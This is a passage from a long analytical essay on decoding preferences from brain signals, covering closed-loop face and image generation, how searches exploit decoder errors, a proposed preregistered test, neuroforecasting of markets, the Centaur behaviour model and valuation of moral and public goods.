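An experimenter could separate a target signal from a value signal by showing the same faces again and asking people to look for blond hair. The target signal would now follow hair colour, while the value signal should still distinguish the faces each person likes. In Lebreton's fMRI experiment, value signals appeared even when people were judging a picture's age. This suggests that a value signal exists that doesn't depend on the task, though the Helsinki decoder may not be using it.

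*Contradicted by the Brain* (2023), a later experiment by the same group, found that 31 people's brain responses to images varied in degree with the preferences they reported. This fits a value signal better than a yes-or-no response to targets. It isn't conclusive, since a face that someone finds very attractive is also a more obvious target than one they find mildly attractive.

It is also unclear how personal the portraits were. One of the researchers told Digital Trends that some of the generated faces looked similar and that some features seem to be generally preferred. The University of Copenhagen's *Computers can now predict our preferences directly from our brain* (2021) describes a related model from the same group that used such shared preferences, predicting attraction partly from a person's own brain signals and partly from other participants' responses. A strict control for personal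 taste would show each volunteer portraits built from other volunteers' brain responses. If people like those as much as the portraits built from their own responses, the system has learned what most people find attractive.

We can't learn much about look-alikes from the 80% figure either, because a portrait built from faces someone likes can differ from a control in age, hair, expression and many other features at once. Calling a face attractive also has no consequences for the volunteer, so this remains a test of stated preference.

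### Steering pictures towards a target response

*MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ran the loop live with ten participants. Each person memorised a target picture for one minute, then looked at other pictures for five seconds each while wearing an EEG cap. The system scored each picture by comparing a numerical summary of the EEG response with a summary for the target. In the next round, it favoured high-scoring pictures and others like them. It could also blend two high-scoring pictures into a new one. Over ten rounds, participants rated the pictures as more and more similar to the target.

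The server picked the target at random, so this loop can succeed whether or not anyone likes the result. The evidence is also limited because the researchers left four of the ten people out of their correlation analyses for poor recordings and didn't document a threshold for exclusion.

In a second task, MindPilot searched for pictures that made people feel good, guided by the participants' ratings rather than their EEG. Average ratings rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 (sad) to 1 (happy). Anyone who cites MindPilot as a system that reads preferences from the brain is combining the results of two separate tasks.

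Most of the other MindPilot results come from simulations, in which a neural network predicts the EEG response to a picture. Li and colleagues trained these networks on a public dataset that separates 16,540 training pictures from 200 test pictures. The live targets also came from a set of 200, apparently the test pictures. The networks' best predictions correlated at 0.34 with real recordings, not far below the maximum of about 0.39 possible given the noise in the data. That is a good result for EEG, but a search that works on predicted responses may not work on a person.

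Some systems don't need a person in the loop. BrainACTIV (Garcia Cerdas and colleagues, 2025) edits a photograph to raise or lower the predicted activity in a chosen visual region. In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) allow more complicated targets, such as raising activity in two regions together. For each person, they trained a model on fMRI responses to 9,000 photographs and tested it on another 1,000. The system then changes an image's numerical description in 300 small steps, each meant to increase the predicted activity. When the target was the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, the images gradually turned into faces. For a region that responds to places, they turned into buildings and landscapes.

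These systems reveal what a visual region responds to but not what anyone likes, since even an ugly car park should activate a place region. An experimenter could in principle target the vmPFC instead, but it would be difficult to train a model to predict vmPFC activity from a picture, because the signal is noisier and depends on personal history as well as the picture's content.

### Disliking a picture or spotting a mistake

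Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, come closer to measuring preference because they tried to decode whether people were satisfied with a picture. Ten people completed 130 trials each. They read a text prompt, saw a picture generated from it, and pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". The best decoder, pretrained on a large collection of other EEG recordings, distinguished the two answers with 80.68% accuracy using two seconds of data that ended 0.3 seconds before the button press.

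But people could be unsatisfied for very different reasons. The researchers mixed prompts that test aesthetics with prompts that test hard requirements, such as the number of objects. If a prompt specifies seven ice cubes and three coins, somebody who sees six ice cubes will press "unsatisfied" even if the picture is beautiful. The brain's response to an obvious mistake may also be easier to detect than mild distaste. The researchers describe the signals they hoped to capture as error processing.

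Reporting accuracy separately for each kind of prompt would help. If the decoder were right 90% of the time about wrong pictures and 55% of the time about matters of taste, and there were five prompts of the first kind for every two of the second, its overall accuracy would be 80%, but it would be of little use for choosing between two portraits.

The way the researchers selected their data probably also raised the accuracy. Participants judged each picture twice, and the researchers dropped trials where the two answers differed. This gives cleaner labels but removes the close cases, which are the ones Kross cares about. The researchers don't specify how they divided trials between training and testing. If several people saw the same pictures and the researchers pooled their recordings, the decoder could have learned about a test picture from another person's response to it.

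Zhang and colleagues then used the decoder to control several image generators. Whenever it detected dissatisfaction, a language model used the prompt and picture to write a critique and revise the prompt, up to five times. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of satisfactory pictures rose from 65% to 92%, as judged by a panel of five people.

The EEG may have produced this gain by selecting the better pictures. Suppose every new picture had the same 65% chance of being satisfactory, however the prompt was rewritten, and the decoder was right 80% of the time about both satisfactory and unsatisfactory pictures. It would accept 52% of all pictures correctly and 7% wrongly, so about 88% of accepted pictures would be satisfactory. The gain could also have come from the language model, if it detected the missing ice cube and fixed it, which requires no brain data. The researchers compared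 the final pictures only with the first ones, so we can't tell how much each contributed. They could find out by adding a condition in which a coin toss decides when to stop rewriting.

### How a search can fool its decoder

A search selects items with high predicted values, and some items score high only because the decoder overestimates them. Suppose a decoder's scores correlate at 0.5 with how much someone really likes each face, and both follow a bell curve. The highest-scoring of 1,000 random faces will score about 3.2 standard deviations above average, but its real appeal will be about 1.6 standard deviations above average. The person will probably still like it, just less than the score suggests.

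The errors can be much worse when the search leaves the range of the training data. Suppose a person's liking for a smile of width x is 4x − x², and the training faces had widths between 0 and 1. A decoder that predicts a liking of 3x is never wrong by more than 0.25 in that range, so it would do well in any test on similar faces. But the person's liking peaks at a width of 2 and then falls, while the decoder's prediction keeps rising. At a width of 5, the decoder predicts a liking of 15, but the true value is −5.

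Chen and colleagues report that NeuroVolve's final images have higher predicted activity in their target regions than natural photographs do. The images may well produce higher activity in the brain too, but the model could also be overestimating the response because the images are unusual. Scanning people while they look at the images would test this. Restricting the search to images that are realistic according to a generator offers some protection against such errors.

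Look-alike portraits may differ only in ways that people can't see. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a neural network mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for people to notice. A search that adjusts an image to raise a model's predicted value may make similar changes by accident. The experimenter would then have two portraits with very different predicted values that look identical to the person choosing between them, who could only guess.

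Recording from a real brain prevents this trick, because a change that the person's visual system doesn't register can't affect the response. But the decoder's output may still be wrong. Since unexpected stimuli increase the P300, a loop designed to maximise it could increasingly generate peculiar faces. Kangassalo's group removed faces with visible defects by hand, which partly avoids this. Li and colleagues note a related limitation of MindPilot, that quite different pictures can evoke similar EEG responses.

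An experimenter can reduce the risk by keeping new faces within the range of the training faces and by scoring them with a second decoder that is trained on separate recordings and not used in the search. If the first decoder's scores keep rising while the second's level off, the search is probably exploiting the first decoder's errors. But the two decoders may share some errors, so it would be safer to stop every few rounds, have the person choose between some of the new faces, and retrain on those choices.

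### A test of Kross's proposal

A convincing test needs pairs of stimuli that look alike, predictions made in advance, choices with consequences, and participants who had no part in developing the method. Experimenters could build such a test with existing tools.

The experimenter can make a pair by moving one portrait's latent vector a small distance in opposite directions, which might narrow the eyes in one version and widen them in the other. Ma and colleagues used a similar idea to make pairs of faces that differed in one attribute, such as age, using labels derived from brain responses pooled across participants. An annotator who didn't know the answers picked the correct face in 75% of the pairs, compared with 52% when the labels were shuffled and 83% when they were assigned by hand. Generators can therefore change one attribute fairly selectively, even when they learn from noisy data,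 though Kross's test requires smaller changes than making someone look old. A separate group of volunteers should confirm that people can see the difference within each pair but still rate the two faces as very similar.

Each person in a pilot group then chooses from each pair several times. The most useful pairs are those on which each person chooses consistently but people disagree with each other. Consistent choices show that there is a preference to predict. When people disagree, a model can't do well just by predicting the popular choice. The experimenter also uses the pilot group to settle every detail of the analysis, and doesn't change the analysis after that.

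The main experiment uses new participants. Each one looks at a set of training faces in the scanner while doing an unrelated task, such as watching for a small dot, so that attractive faces aren't targets. Afterwards, they choose between some of those faces. The experimenter fits a decoder to the brain responses and choices, then fits a second model that predicts the decoder's score from a face's latent vector. This second model can rank portraits that nobody has seen.

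Before anyone sees the test pairs, the experimenter uploads the images, the analysis code and a predicted probability for every person and pair to a time-stamped public registry. The experimenter should also record there which participants or trials will be excluded and why. During the test, the computer randomises which face appears on the left, and the assistant in the room doesn't know the predictions.

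Giving the choices real consequences is awkward with faces. One randomly selected choice could determine which portrait the participant has to look at for five minutes, or which one they receive as a framed print. Package designs for the same chocolate might be easier, and recipes for the chocolate would be better than either, because people would eat what they chose.

The sample size depends on how accurate the experimenter expects the predictor to be. To distinguish 60% accuracy from the 50% that guessing would achieve, with a two-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of success, the number of pairs has to be about

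n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))/0.1)² ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false positives, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The earlier figure of about 150 pairs was for a one-sided test, which is less strict. By an exact calculation, at least 112 of the 194 predictions would have to be correct for the result to be statistically significant.

| Accuracy to detect | Independent pairs needed | Difference in value at which even a perfect model reaches only this accuracy |
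|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 194 | 0.41 |
| 65% | 85 | 0.62 |
| 70% | 47 | 0.85 |

The last column comes from the logit choice rule and shows why the pilot group matters. If the two faces in a typical pair differ in value by only 0.2, the experimenter needs 783 pairs even with perfect knowledge of what everyone likes. A realistic decoder will be far from perfect, so to reach 60% it needs pairs that differ by considerably more than 0.41.

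Predictions for the same person are not independent either, since decoders work better for some people than for others. If each person judges m pairs, and the correlation between outcomes for the same person is ρ, the experimenter has to multiply the number of pairs by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With a correlation of 0.05 and 10 pairs per person, the required number of pairs rises from 194 to 282, which takes 29 people. With 50 pairs per person, it rises to 670, which takes 14 people. The 29-person design gives better evidence that the method works for people in general. In either design, each participant should get different pairs, or the result may depend on a few unusual faces.

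Once the predictor has passed the test on fixed pairs, the experimenter can run the closed loop with the same people. Each person then chooses between the face their own loop produced and a similar-looking face from a loop that followed someone else's brain responses. A predictor that did well on the fixed pairs could still fail this test, because the search can find faces that the predictor wrongly rates highly.

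## Checking whether brain data add anything to asking and observing

Scanner time can cost hundreds of dollars an hour, so a brain-based predictor has to beat cheaper ones to be worth using. A model that predicted the right portrait 65% of the time could pass the test in the previous section, but it would be a waste of money if a ten-minute questionnaire predicted the right one 80% of the time.

### Cheaper ways to predict a choice

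The simplest rule, which needs no data about the individual, is to predict that each person will choose what most other people chose. If 70% of people take chocolate over crisps, predicting chocolate for everybody is right 70% of the time. Over many pairs, the rule's success rate is the average size of the majority. A model based on brain data could do quite well just by detecting what nearly everyone likes, and the experimenter would notice this only by comparing the model with the rule. On the pairs proposed in the previous section, the rule is right only about 50% of the time because people disagree about them.

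Asking people what they prefer works better than using brain data. Smith and colleagues didn't test whether brain data improved on ratings, but the ratings people gave after choosing matched at least 85% of their choices, compared with 61.3% for the brain model.

An experimenter can also use the person's past choices. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, used data from two studies, with 15 and 40 participants, in which people chose which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in four or five features, such as how many years of life they would gain. They fitted models to 70% of each person's choices and tested them on the other 30%. Logistic regression, which weights the features and adds them up, predicted 90% of the test choices correctly in one study and 89% in the other. A more elaborate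 model, which allowed a feature to stop mattering beyond some threshold, predicted 90% correctly in both. That leaves little room for brain data to improve the predictions. But each patient was fully described by a few numbers, and nobody has a similar list for what makes a face attractive.

Researchers can also use ratings and choices to rank portraits that nobody has seen. A cheaper version of the test in the previous section would skip the scanner and predict the person's ratings directly from the faces' latent vectors. It would also yield more data, because someone can rate 720 faces in an hour at five seconds each, whereas Smith and colleagues' scans covered only 100 snacks in about the same time.

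### Incremental validity

Incremental validity is the improvement in prediction from adding a new measure to the ones an experimenter already has. It can be zero even when the new measure predicts well by itself.

Suppose a woman rates some snacks and then chooses from 100 pairs of them. In 70 pairs, she gave the two snacks different ratings, and she chooses the higher-rated one in 63 of these. In the other 30, the ratings are tied, so the experimenter has to guess and gets about 15 right. Ratings alone therefore predict 78 of her 100 choices. A brain model predicts 60 of them, but this could mean two different things:

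| What the brain data contain | Ratings alone | Brain data alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information that the ratings missed | 78% | 60% | 81% |
| A noisier version of the ratings | 78% | 60% | 78% |

In the first row, the brain model is right for 60% of both tied and untied pairs. The experimenter uses the ratings when they differ and the brain model when they tie, and so predicts 18 of the 30 tied pairs correctly instead of the 15 expected from guessing. In the second row, the brain model is right for 64% of the untied pairs but only 50% of the tied ones, which are the only pairs where the experimenter needs it.

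Accuracy can miss part of the benefit of brain data, because they can improve the predicted probabilities without changing which snack is predicted. In the untied pairs, the woman chooses the higher-rated snack nine times out of ten, so it is always the better prediction. But if the errors of the two sources are independent, she will choose it 93% of the time when the brain model agrees with the ratings and 86% when it doesn't.

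Small gains are also hard to detect. Distinguishing 60% accuracy from guessing takes 194 pairs, by the formula in the previous section. Only 30% of the pairs in this example are tied, so the experimenter would need about 650 pairs in total to detect the improvement from 78% to 81%.

### What scans add for one person

*When Brain Beats Behavior* (Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson, 2017) compared brain scans with ratings of the same items. Thirty people were scanned while they decided whether to fund each of 36 documentary films raising money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. For each film, they saw a picture for two seconds and a description for six, then answered yes or no. Each person had $5 to spend, and one randomly selected choice counted. Afterwards, they rated how much they liked each project, how likely they thought it was to reach its funding target, and how it had made them feel.

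Ratings alone predicted 86.4% of held-out choices, activity in a few brain regions predicted 57.8%, and the two together predicted 85.7%. The test set seems to have contained about 150 choices, so the drop from 86.4% to 85.7% amounts to one choice. A test this small could miss a gain of a few percentage points, but a large gain is unlikely.

The comparison somewhat favours the ratings, because people gave them after choosing and may have adjusted them to fit their choices. Ratings collected a week earlier would probably predict less well. The researchers also fitted one model to everybody, which may have made predictions from the brain data less accurate, since people's brains differ.

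Kislov, Shestakova and colleagues (2023), in *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal*, found much the same with food. They scanned 22 people who had not eaten for three hours while they accepted or rejected 78 dishes from a restaurant chain's new menu, knowing they would get a voucher for one of them. The participants then said how much they liked each dish, whether they had tried it and whether they were satisfied with the price. These answers explained 69% of the variation in how many participants accepted each dish. Adding each dish's price and weight, along with activity in the right ventral striatum, left the figure at 69%.

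EEG may add more. Adam Hakim and colleagues reported in 2018 that combining several EEG measures improved predictions of people's preferences beyond those from traditional measurements. Such a gain matters more if people rated each item than if they answered a general questionnaire, which is much easier to improve on.

### Forecasting a market from thirty scans

Neuroforecasting uses the brain responses of a small group to forecast the choices of a much larger group of other people. Rotterdam School of Management (2025) claimed that marketers could predict which products will succeed by scanning "just a few dozen people".

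The crowdfunding experiment is one of the main sources of this claim. The researchers scanned 30 participants before anyone knew which of the 36 films would reach their funding targets. Weeks later, 18 films had succeeded and 18 had failed. The researchers used the participants' averaged responses to each film to forecast these outcomes, then repeated the experiment with 32 new people and 36 new films.

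| Data from the laboratory group | Correct forecasts, first experiment | Correct forecasts, repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Choices and ratings | 52.9% | 55.8% |
| Activity in selected brain regions | 59.1% | 61.1% |
| Both | 56.5% | 59.3% |

The ratings predicted the participants' own choices very well but hardly helped to forecast what strangers did on Kickstarter. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex also predicted participants' own choices but not the films' success, while activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, was related to both. A model that used activity across the whole brain correctly forecast 67% of the outcomes in the first experiment.

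In 2015, Vinod Venkatraman and colleagues compared more methods, using 37 30-second television advertisements. They collected ratings, eye movements, heart rate, skin conductance, EEG and fMRI, and tried to forecast how much each advertisement increased sales. Only the ratings and nucleus accumbens activity, measured in 33 people, forecast the increase. Ratings can therefore forecast a market too, at least for advertisements.

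Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, reused brain scans from two earlier experiments, analysing 32 people who saw Kickstarter films and 33 who saw YouTube videos. They recruited new online participants rather than using outcomes on those websites. In the film experiment, 2,956 people saw the 36 films in pairs and picked the one they preferred in each. In the video experiment, 992 people watched the first 15 seconds of 32 videos and said whether they wanted to see more.

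The researchers also ranked the online participants by how closely they resembled the laboratory group in age, education and other characteristics, and analysed the most and least similar quarters separately. The table shows how much of the variation in online popularity each model explained. The brain model used activity in the nucleus accumbens and medial prefrontal cortex.

| Online group | Laboratory choices | Brain activity | Both |
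|---|---|---|---|
| Films, everyone | 10% | 25% | 31% |
| Films, most similar quarter | 19% | 21% | 36% |
| Films, least similar quarter | 8% | 23% | 27% |
| Videos, everyone | 0.5% | 22% | 23% |

Here, the brain data improved predictions beyond what choices alone achieved. Even for people who resembled the laboratory group, adding the group's brain activity to its choices raised the explained variation from 19% to 36%. For people who resembled the group less, its choices were less informative, but its nucleus accumbens activity was not.

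### Why a brain response might generalise better than a choice

It seems odd that a person's brain signal could forecast other people's choices better than the person's own choice does, since the signal helps to produce that choice. Genevsky and colleagues explain this by dividing an option's value into a part that people share and a part specific to the individual. They propose that an early emotional reaction, which they associate with the nucleus accumbens, mostly reflects the shared part. In their account, people then consider their own memories, plans and circumstances, partly in the medial prefrontal cortex, so the final choice reflects both parts.

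Suppose a film about surfing has a shared value of 1 and a film about gardening has a shared value of 2. Students add 2 to the surfing film and subtract 1 from the gardening film, while everyone else subtracts 1 from the surfing film and adds 1 to the gardening film. Students then value surfing at 3 and gardening at 1, so a laboratory that tests students would forecast that the surfing film will do better. Everyone else values them at 0 and 3. A brain signal that followed only the shared values would correctly forecast that the gardening film will do better. Testing more students would not fix the forecast based on their choices, because they all differ from the public in the same way.

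The theory implies that people's responses should agree more in the nucleus accumbens than in the medial prefrontal cortex. The researchers report agreement of 0.44 in the nucleus accumbens and 0.27 in the medial prefrontal cortex for the films, and 0.41 and 0.20 for the videos. Only the nucleus accumbens figures were statistically significant. But this doesn't show that the regions differ, since a significant result and a nearly significant one can easily come from similar underlying values.

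The accompanying statistics also imply that these figures describe the reliability of the group's average response. By the formula given earlier for averaging repeated showings, a group figure of 0.44 from 32 people corresponds to an agreement of only about 0.02 between any two of them. The shared signal is therefore almost undetectable without averaging across the group. This may help explain why scans can be of some use for markets but add so little to predictions for an individual.

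Laboratory choices may also have predicted poorly because the samples were small. If 40% of a population would fund a film, the share of yes answers in a random group of 30 has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. An experimenter could survey far more people for the cost of 30 scans, and with 3,000 the standard error would be 0.9 points. So comparing a scan and a questionnaire from the same 30 people understates how well a questionnaire could predict for the same money. But surveying thousands of people doesn't guarantee a good forecast. The 2,956 online participants' preferences had a correlation of only 0.12 with the films' actual results on Kickstarter, and the corresponding figure for the videos was 0.24.

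### How much the market forecasts prove

Those low correlations also make the 2025 results less impressive than some reports suggested. The scans were related to the answers 2,956 people gave in an online task, which an experimenter could learn by asking them. Those answers were barely related to what happened on the real website, although Neuroscience News' *Brain Activity Can Predict Crowd Behavior* said that the scans had predicted the "real-world choices of thousands".

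The 2017 experiments did use real outcomes, but only 36 each time. Random guessing would get at least 21 of 36 (58%) right about one time in five. The paper reports a p-value of 0.008 for the 59.1% result, which is hard to obtain from 36 independent films. The whole-brain result of 67% is more convincing, since random guessing would do that well only about 3% of the time. However, the researchers had set the number of voxels in this kind of model to the level that gave the highest accuracy.

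Simple rules also do surprisingly well. In the repeat of the experiment, 22 of the 36 films failed, so predicting failure for every film would have been right 61.1% of the time, the same as the brain model. The researchers compared their model with a chance level of 50%, which is appropriate only if they first balanced the successes and failures. They describe doing this for individual choices but not for films.

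In the first experiment, each film came with a picture of a face, a place or text. Ten of the 12 films with a face reached their target, compared with two of the 12 with a place and six of the 12 with text. Forecasting success for faces and failure for places, and tossing a coin for text, would be right for about 26 of the 36 films, or 72%. This rule, which requires only a glance at the web page, would have beaten both brain models, though it has an unfair advantage because it comes from the same outcomes it forecasts. The researchers accounted for picture type in their regressions and still found a relationship between nucleus accumbens activity and success, so the activity didn't merely reflect whether a picture showed a face.

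Those regressions may also have some leakage. The researchers used brain activity from the moments in each trial when films that later succeeded differed significantly from films that failed. The predictor was therefore chosen using the outcomes it was meant to predict, much like selecting voxels on all the data before cross-validating. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by using the same four seconds for every item. However, it fits and evaluates each model on the same films, and two useless predictors would explain about 6% of the variation among 36 films by chance.

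Its advice on sample size calls for similar caution. The researchers repeatedly drew smaller groups from their participants and concluded that 20 to 25 people seemed sufficient. But they used the same 36 films or 32 videos each time, and scanning more people can't make up for having too few items. With 36 films, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.2 to 0.7.

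By mid-2017, at least eight published fMRI studies had forecast some aggregate outcome, such as song downloads, calls to a helpline or loans. They scanned 18 to 47 people and used 6 to 80 items. The predictive region was sometimes the nucleus accumbens, sometimes the medial prefrontal cortex and sometimes a combination. This may be because markets differ, as some of the researchers suggest, or because laboratories tried several regions and published whichever predicted the outcome. In at least three of the eight studies, some kind of rating also forecast the outcome.

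The restaurant study is a useful check because it comes from a different laboratory, has more items and uses a year of real sales from 47 restaurants. Kislov and colleagues tried three locations within the right ventral striatum. Activity in the location they identified from their own participants' preferences correlated with sales at 0.28. The correlations for the two locations taken from earlier research were 0.20 and 0.15, neither statistically significant. Price, weight, choices and survey answers together explained 28% of the variation in sales, and adding activity from the best location raised this to 33%.

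In neuroforecasting, the average brain response seems to contain some information that people's answers miss, but probably not nearly enough to pick winning products from a few dozen scans. A laboratory could test this by registering its choice of brain region and model in advance, forecasting the success of several hundred products, and comparing its accuracy with that of a survey of equal cost.

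### Models trained on behaviour alone

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a model called Centaur without using any brain data. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model made by Meta, and trained it further on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They kept the original model's parameters fixed and trained only a set of added parameters amounting to 0.15% of its size, which took about five days on one processor.

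The researchers scored each model by the probability it gave to the response a person made. The table converts their scores into a typical probability (a geometric mean). Psychologists designed the cognitive models for the particular kind of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without extra training | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in the training experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A known task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
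| A gambling task with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None tested |

The new cover story replaced spaceships with magic carpets. The training data included gambling tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The data contained no logical reasoning, so the logical reasoning task is the hardest test. Centaur still did better than Llama on it, but its 19% is low in absolute terms. The questions were based on the American law school admission test, which normally offers five answers, and spreading the probability evenly over five would give 20%.

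Centaur's input normally includes a participant's earlier responses in an experiment, and critics suspect that it relies on them too heavily when predicting the next one. People have habits, such as repeating their last choice or alternating between two buttons, and a model can use these to predict choices without understanding the task. The preprint *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* found that Centaur beat the cognitive models even when its input left out the task, but did worse than them in other tasks when the researchers removed the choice history.

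In a related test, critics took the four tasks on which Centaur matched people best and replaced the instructions with an order to always choose the option labelled J. A model that followed this order would have stopped predicting people's choices, but Centaur still generally predicted them better than the cognitive models did. When Live Science reported these findings in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Centaur's developers had not responded to its questions.

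A shop that wants to know what a customer will buy next needs only accurate predictions, so its model can use the customer's habits. But a habit of pressing the left button doesn't indicate which of two new portraits a person will like, so an experimenter testing Kross's idea should check how well the model predicts without the person's choice history.

The other criticisms concern whether Centaur explains how people think. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanism for human thought and could model almost any data with statistical regularities, including data that didn't come from humans. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds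 that researchers who compare only outputs can't distinguish a system that thinks as people do from one that doesn't.

Binz and colleagues have some evidence beyond Centaur's outputs. Centaur's internal activity predicted fMRI recordings of people doing one of the tasks better after the model was trained on behaviour. But two systems can contain similar information and use it differently, so the result doesn't identify which of Centaur's computations also occur in the brain. Kross wanted to know how the brain arrived at a ranking, and a model trained only on behaviour is a much weaker alternative to brain recordings for answering that question than for predicting choices.

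Centaur also works only with experiments that can be described in words. Two portraits that differ by a slight narrowing of the eyes might have the same written description, and Centaur could not then tell them apart. A model that takes images as input could avoid this problem. An experimenter could train one on many choices between faces, add a participant's own ratings, and then add their brain responses to see whether these further improved the predictions.

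## Extending the measurement from goods to moral and public values

An experimenter can test people's preferences between snacks by letting them eat the one they choose. Many of the preferences that matter most to governments and moral philosophers can't be tested this way, because the experimenter can't deliver the outcome at the end of a session. For example, people care about forests they will never visit and about children who will be born after they die. Many of these outcomes are also shared, so one person's choice barely affects what happens.

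### Charity and moral judgement

Charitable giving is the easiest of these cases to study because an experimenter can make the donations real. In *Value Computations in Ventral Medial Prefrontal Cortex during Charitable Decision Making*, Hare, Camerer and colleagues (2010) scanned people while they donated to different charities. Activity in the vmPFC rose with the value people placed on voluntary donations. The area overlapped considerably with areas where activity varies with the value of basic rewards, so they suggested that the brain may use a common system for both. An earlier study, *Human fronto-mesolimbic networks guide decisions about charitable donation*, found that giving anonymously to real causes engaged the reward system in the same way as receiving money.

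Evidence from brain damage supports this. According to the review *Economic and social values in the brain*, patients with vmPFC damage showed less concern for other people's payoffs in economic games. Another review, *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*, describes a wider network of brain regions, including a lateral part of the prefrontal cortex that is more active when people override a selfish impulse.

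It is less clear whether the signal reflects how much someone values the outcome or the act of giving. A woman who gives $20 to a food bank may want people to have the meals, or she may enjoy giving, which economists call warm glow. An experimenter could separate the two by telling her that a foundation will pay for the meals if she doesn't. The same people then eat either way, so any value she still places on donating must come from the act of giving.

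In 2010, Amitai Shenhav and Joshua Greene asked people in a scanner how morally acceptable it would be to sacrifice one person to save a group, and varied the group's size and its chance of dying without the sacrifice. Activity in the vmPFC and ventral striatum varied with the combination of the two numbers, much as it does with the expected value of a gamble. However, the dilemmas were imaginary, and a person can find an act acceptable without wanting anyone to do it.

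People's moral preferences also depend on more than outcomes. *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation* points out that the value of cooperating depends partly on shared beliefs about right and wrong. Someone may be happy to split $10 equally with a stranger but resent the same split if they earned the money and the stranger did nothing. A predictor that took only the two payments as input would treat these as the same option.

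### Places that people may never visit

Passive-use value is economists' term for the value people place on something they don't use, such as a remote wilderness. Economists can't infer this value from purchases, so they ask people what they would pay to protect the place, a method called contingent valuation. American officials used this method to assess the damage after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska.

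*The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* looked for a brain signal that correlates with people's answers to contingent valuation questions. It found value signals for snacks, consumer goods and daily activities, but not for environmental proposals.

The researchers briefed 30 people on six proposals, then showed them a picture representing each one for two seconds at a time in the scanner. The participants then said whether they would accept various increases in their utility bills to fund each proposal. They claimed to value the proposals far more than the snacks, yet their vmPFC responded less to the proposals. Anyone who converted vmPFC activity into dollars would have concluded that the participants preferred the snacks.

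The researchers suggest several explanations. The proposals were hypothetical, which can weaken value signals, although the ratings of daily activities also had no consequences and still matched brain activity. Two seconds may be too short to evaluate a policy. Participants may also have lacked a very stable ranking of the proposals. Fifteen of them later bid on the same proposals and chose between them, and the amounts they had said they would pay correlated at 0.55 with their bids and 0.39 with their choices.

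The correlation between stated value and vmPFC activity was 0.34 across the six proposals, compared with 0.88 across six ordinary goods. With so few items, chance could easily produce that gap, so the missing signal for the proposals is weaker evidence than it seems. However, a separate analysis comparing each person's most and least preferred items found a significant difference between the proposals and the goods.

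Nik Sawe and Brian Knutson used real donations instead. Stanford University's *Stanford scientists see how the brain makes environmental decisions* reports that they scanned 20 people who were deciding whether to give money to protect state and national parks from proposed developments. The National Parks Conservation Association says participants first saw a picture of a park with its name, then the same picture next to an image of a proposed use for part of the land.

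Sawe's dissertation, *The neuroeconomics of environmental decision-making*, reports that famous parks activated part of the brain's reward pathway, but that how much people would donate depended more on their dislike of the development than on their liking for the park. Donations were predicted by activity in the anterior insula, which is associated with negative feelings, while activity in the medial prefrontal cortex predicted not giving.

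If a decoder trained on snacks had learned that more medial prefrontal activity means a more attractive option, it would therefore tend to predict the smallest donations from the people who gave the most. Kross's restriction to gradients of pleasure would make this problem worse, because the training data would then contain nothing that people wanted to prevent.

In Stanford University's *How emotions sway decisions*, Sawe offers the "hunch" that people donate because they are outraged at whoever proposed the development and want to punish them. If so, people should pay less to save a valley from a landslide than from a mining company, even if the damage would be the same. A government estimating the valley's value would then have to subtract the amount people gave to punish the developer. But the donations may also reflect a wish to avoid a loss, which is an ordinary part of preferring an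 intact valley to a ruined one.

People's answers about distant outcomes can also fail to reflect how large the outcome is, and scanning might not fix this. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were about $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People may have been valuing the image of an oil-soaked bird, which is the same in all three cases. A brain response to that image would probably not depend on the number of birds either.

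### Making honesty pay

Even when people know what a public good is worth to them, they may have a reason to lie about it. Suppose five neighbours are considering a security guard who costs $25. Three of them value the guard at $9 and two at $1, for a total of $29, so the guard is worth hiring. But if those who report a high value pay more, each of the three is tempted to report $1 and let the others pay, which is known as the free-rider problem.

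Ideally, a group would use a rule with four properties: the group buys the good exactly when its total value exceeds the cost, honesty is everyone's best strategy whatever the others do, the taxes add up to the cost, and nobody expects to lose by taking part. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that no rule has all four if it relies only on what people report.

Krajbich and colleagues (2009), in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*, got around this by adding a brain scan. Ten people each played 50 rounds. In each round, a screen told them what an imaginary public good was worth to them, either a low value of $0 to $2 or a high value of $8 to $10. They would receive this amount if the group bought the good. A classifier then used their brain's response to that screen to label the value as low or high, and the participants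 reported it as low or high themselves. If the group bought the good, each person's tax depended on both:

| Participant's report | Classified as low | Classified as high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Receives $20 | Pays $30 |
| High | Pays $16 | Pays $1 |

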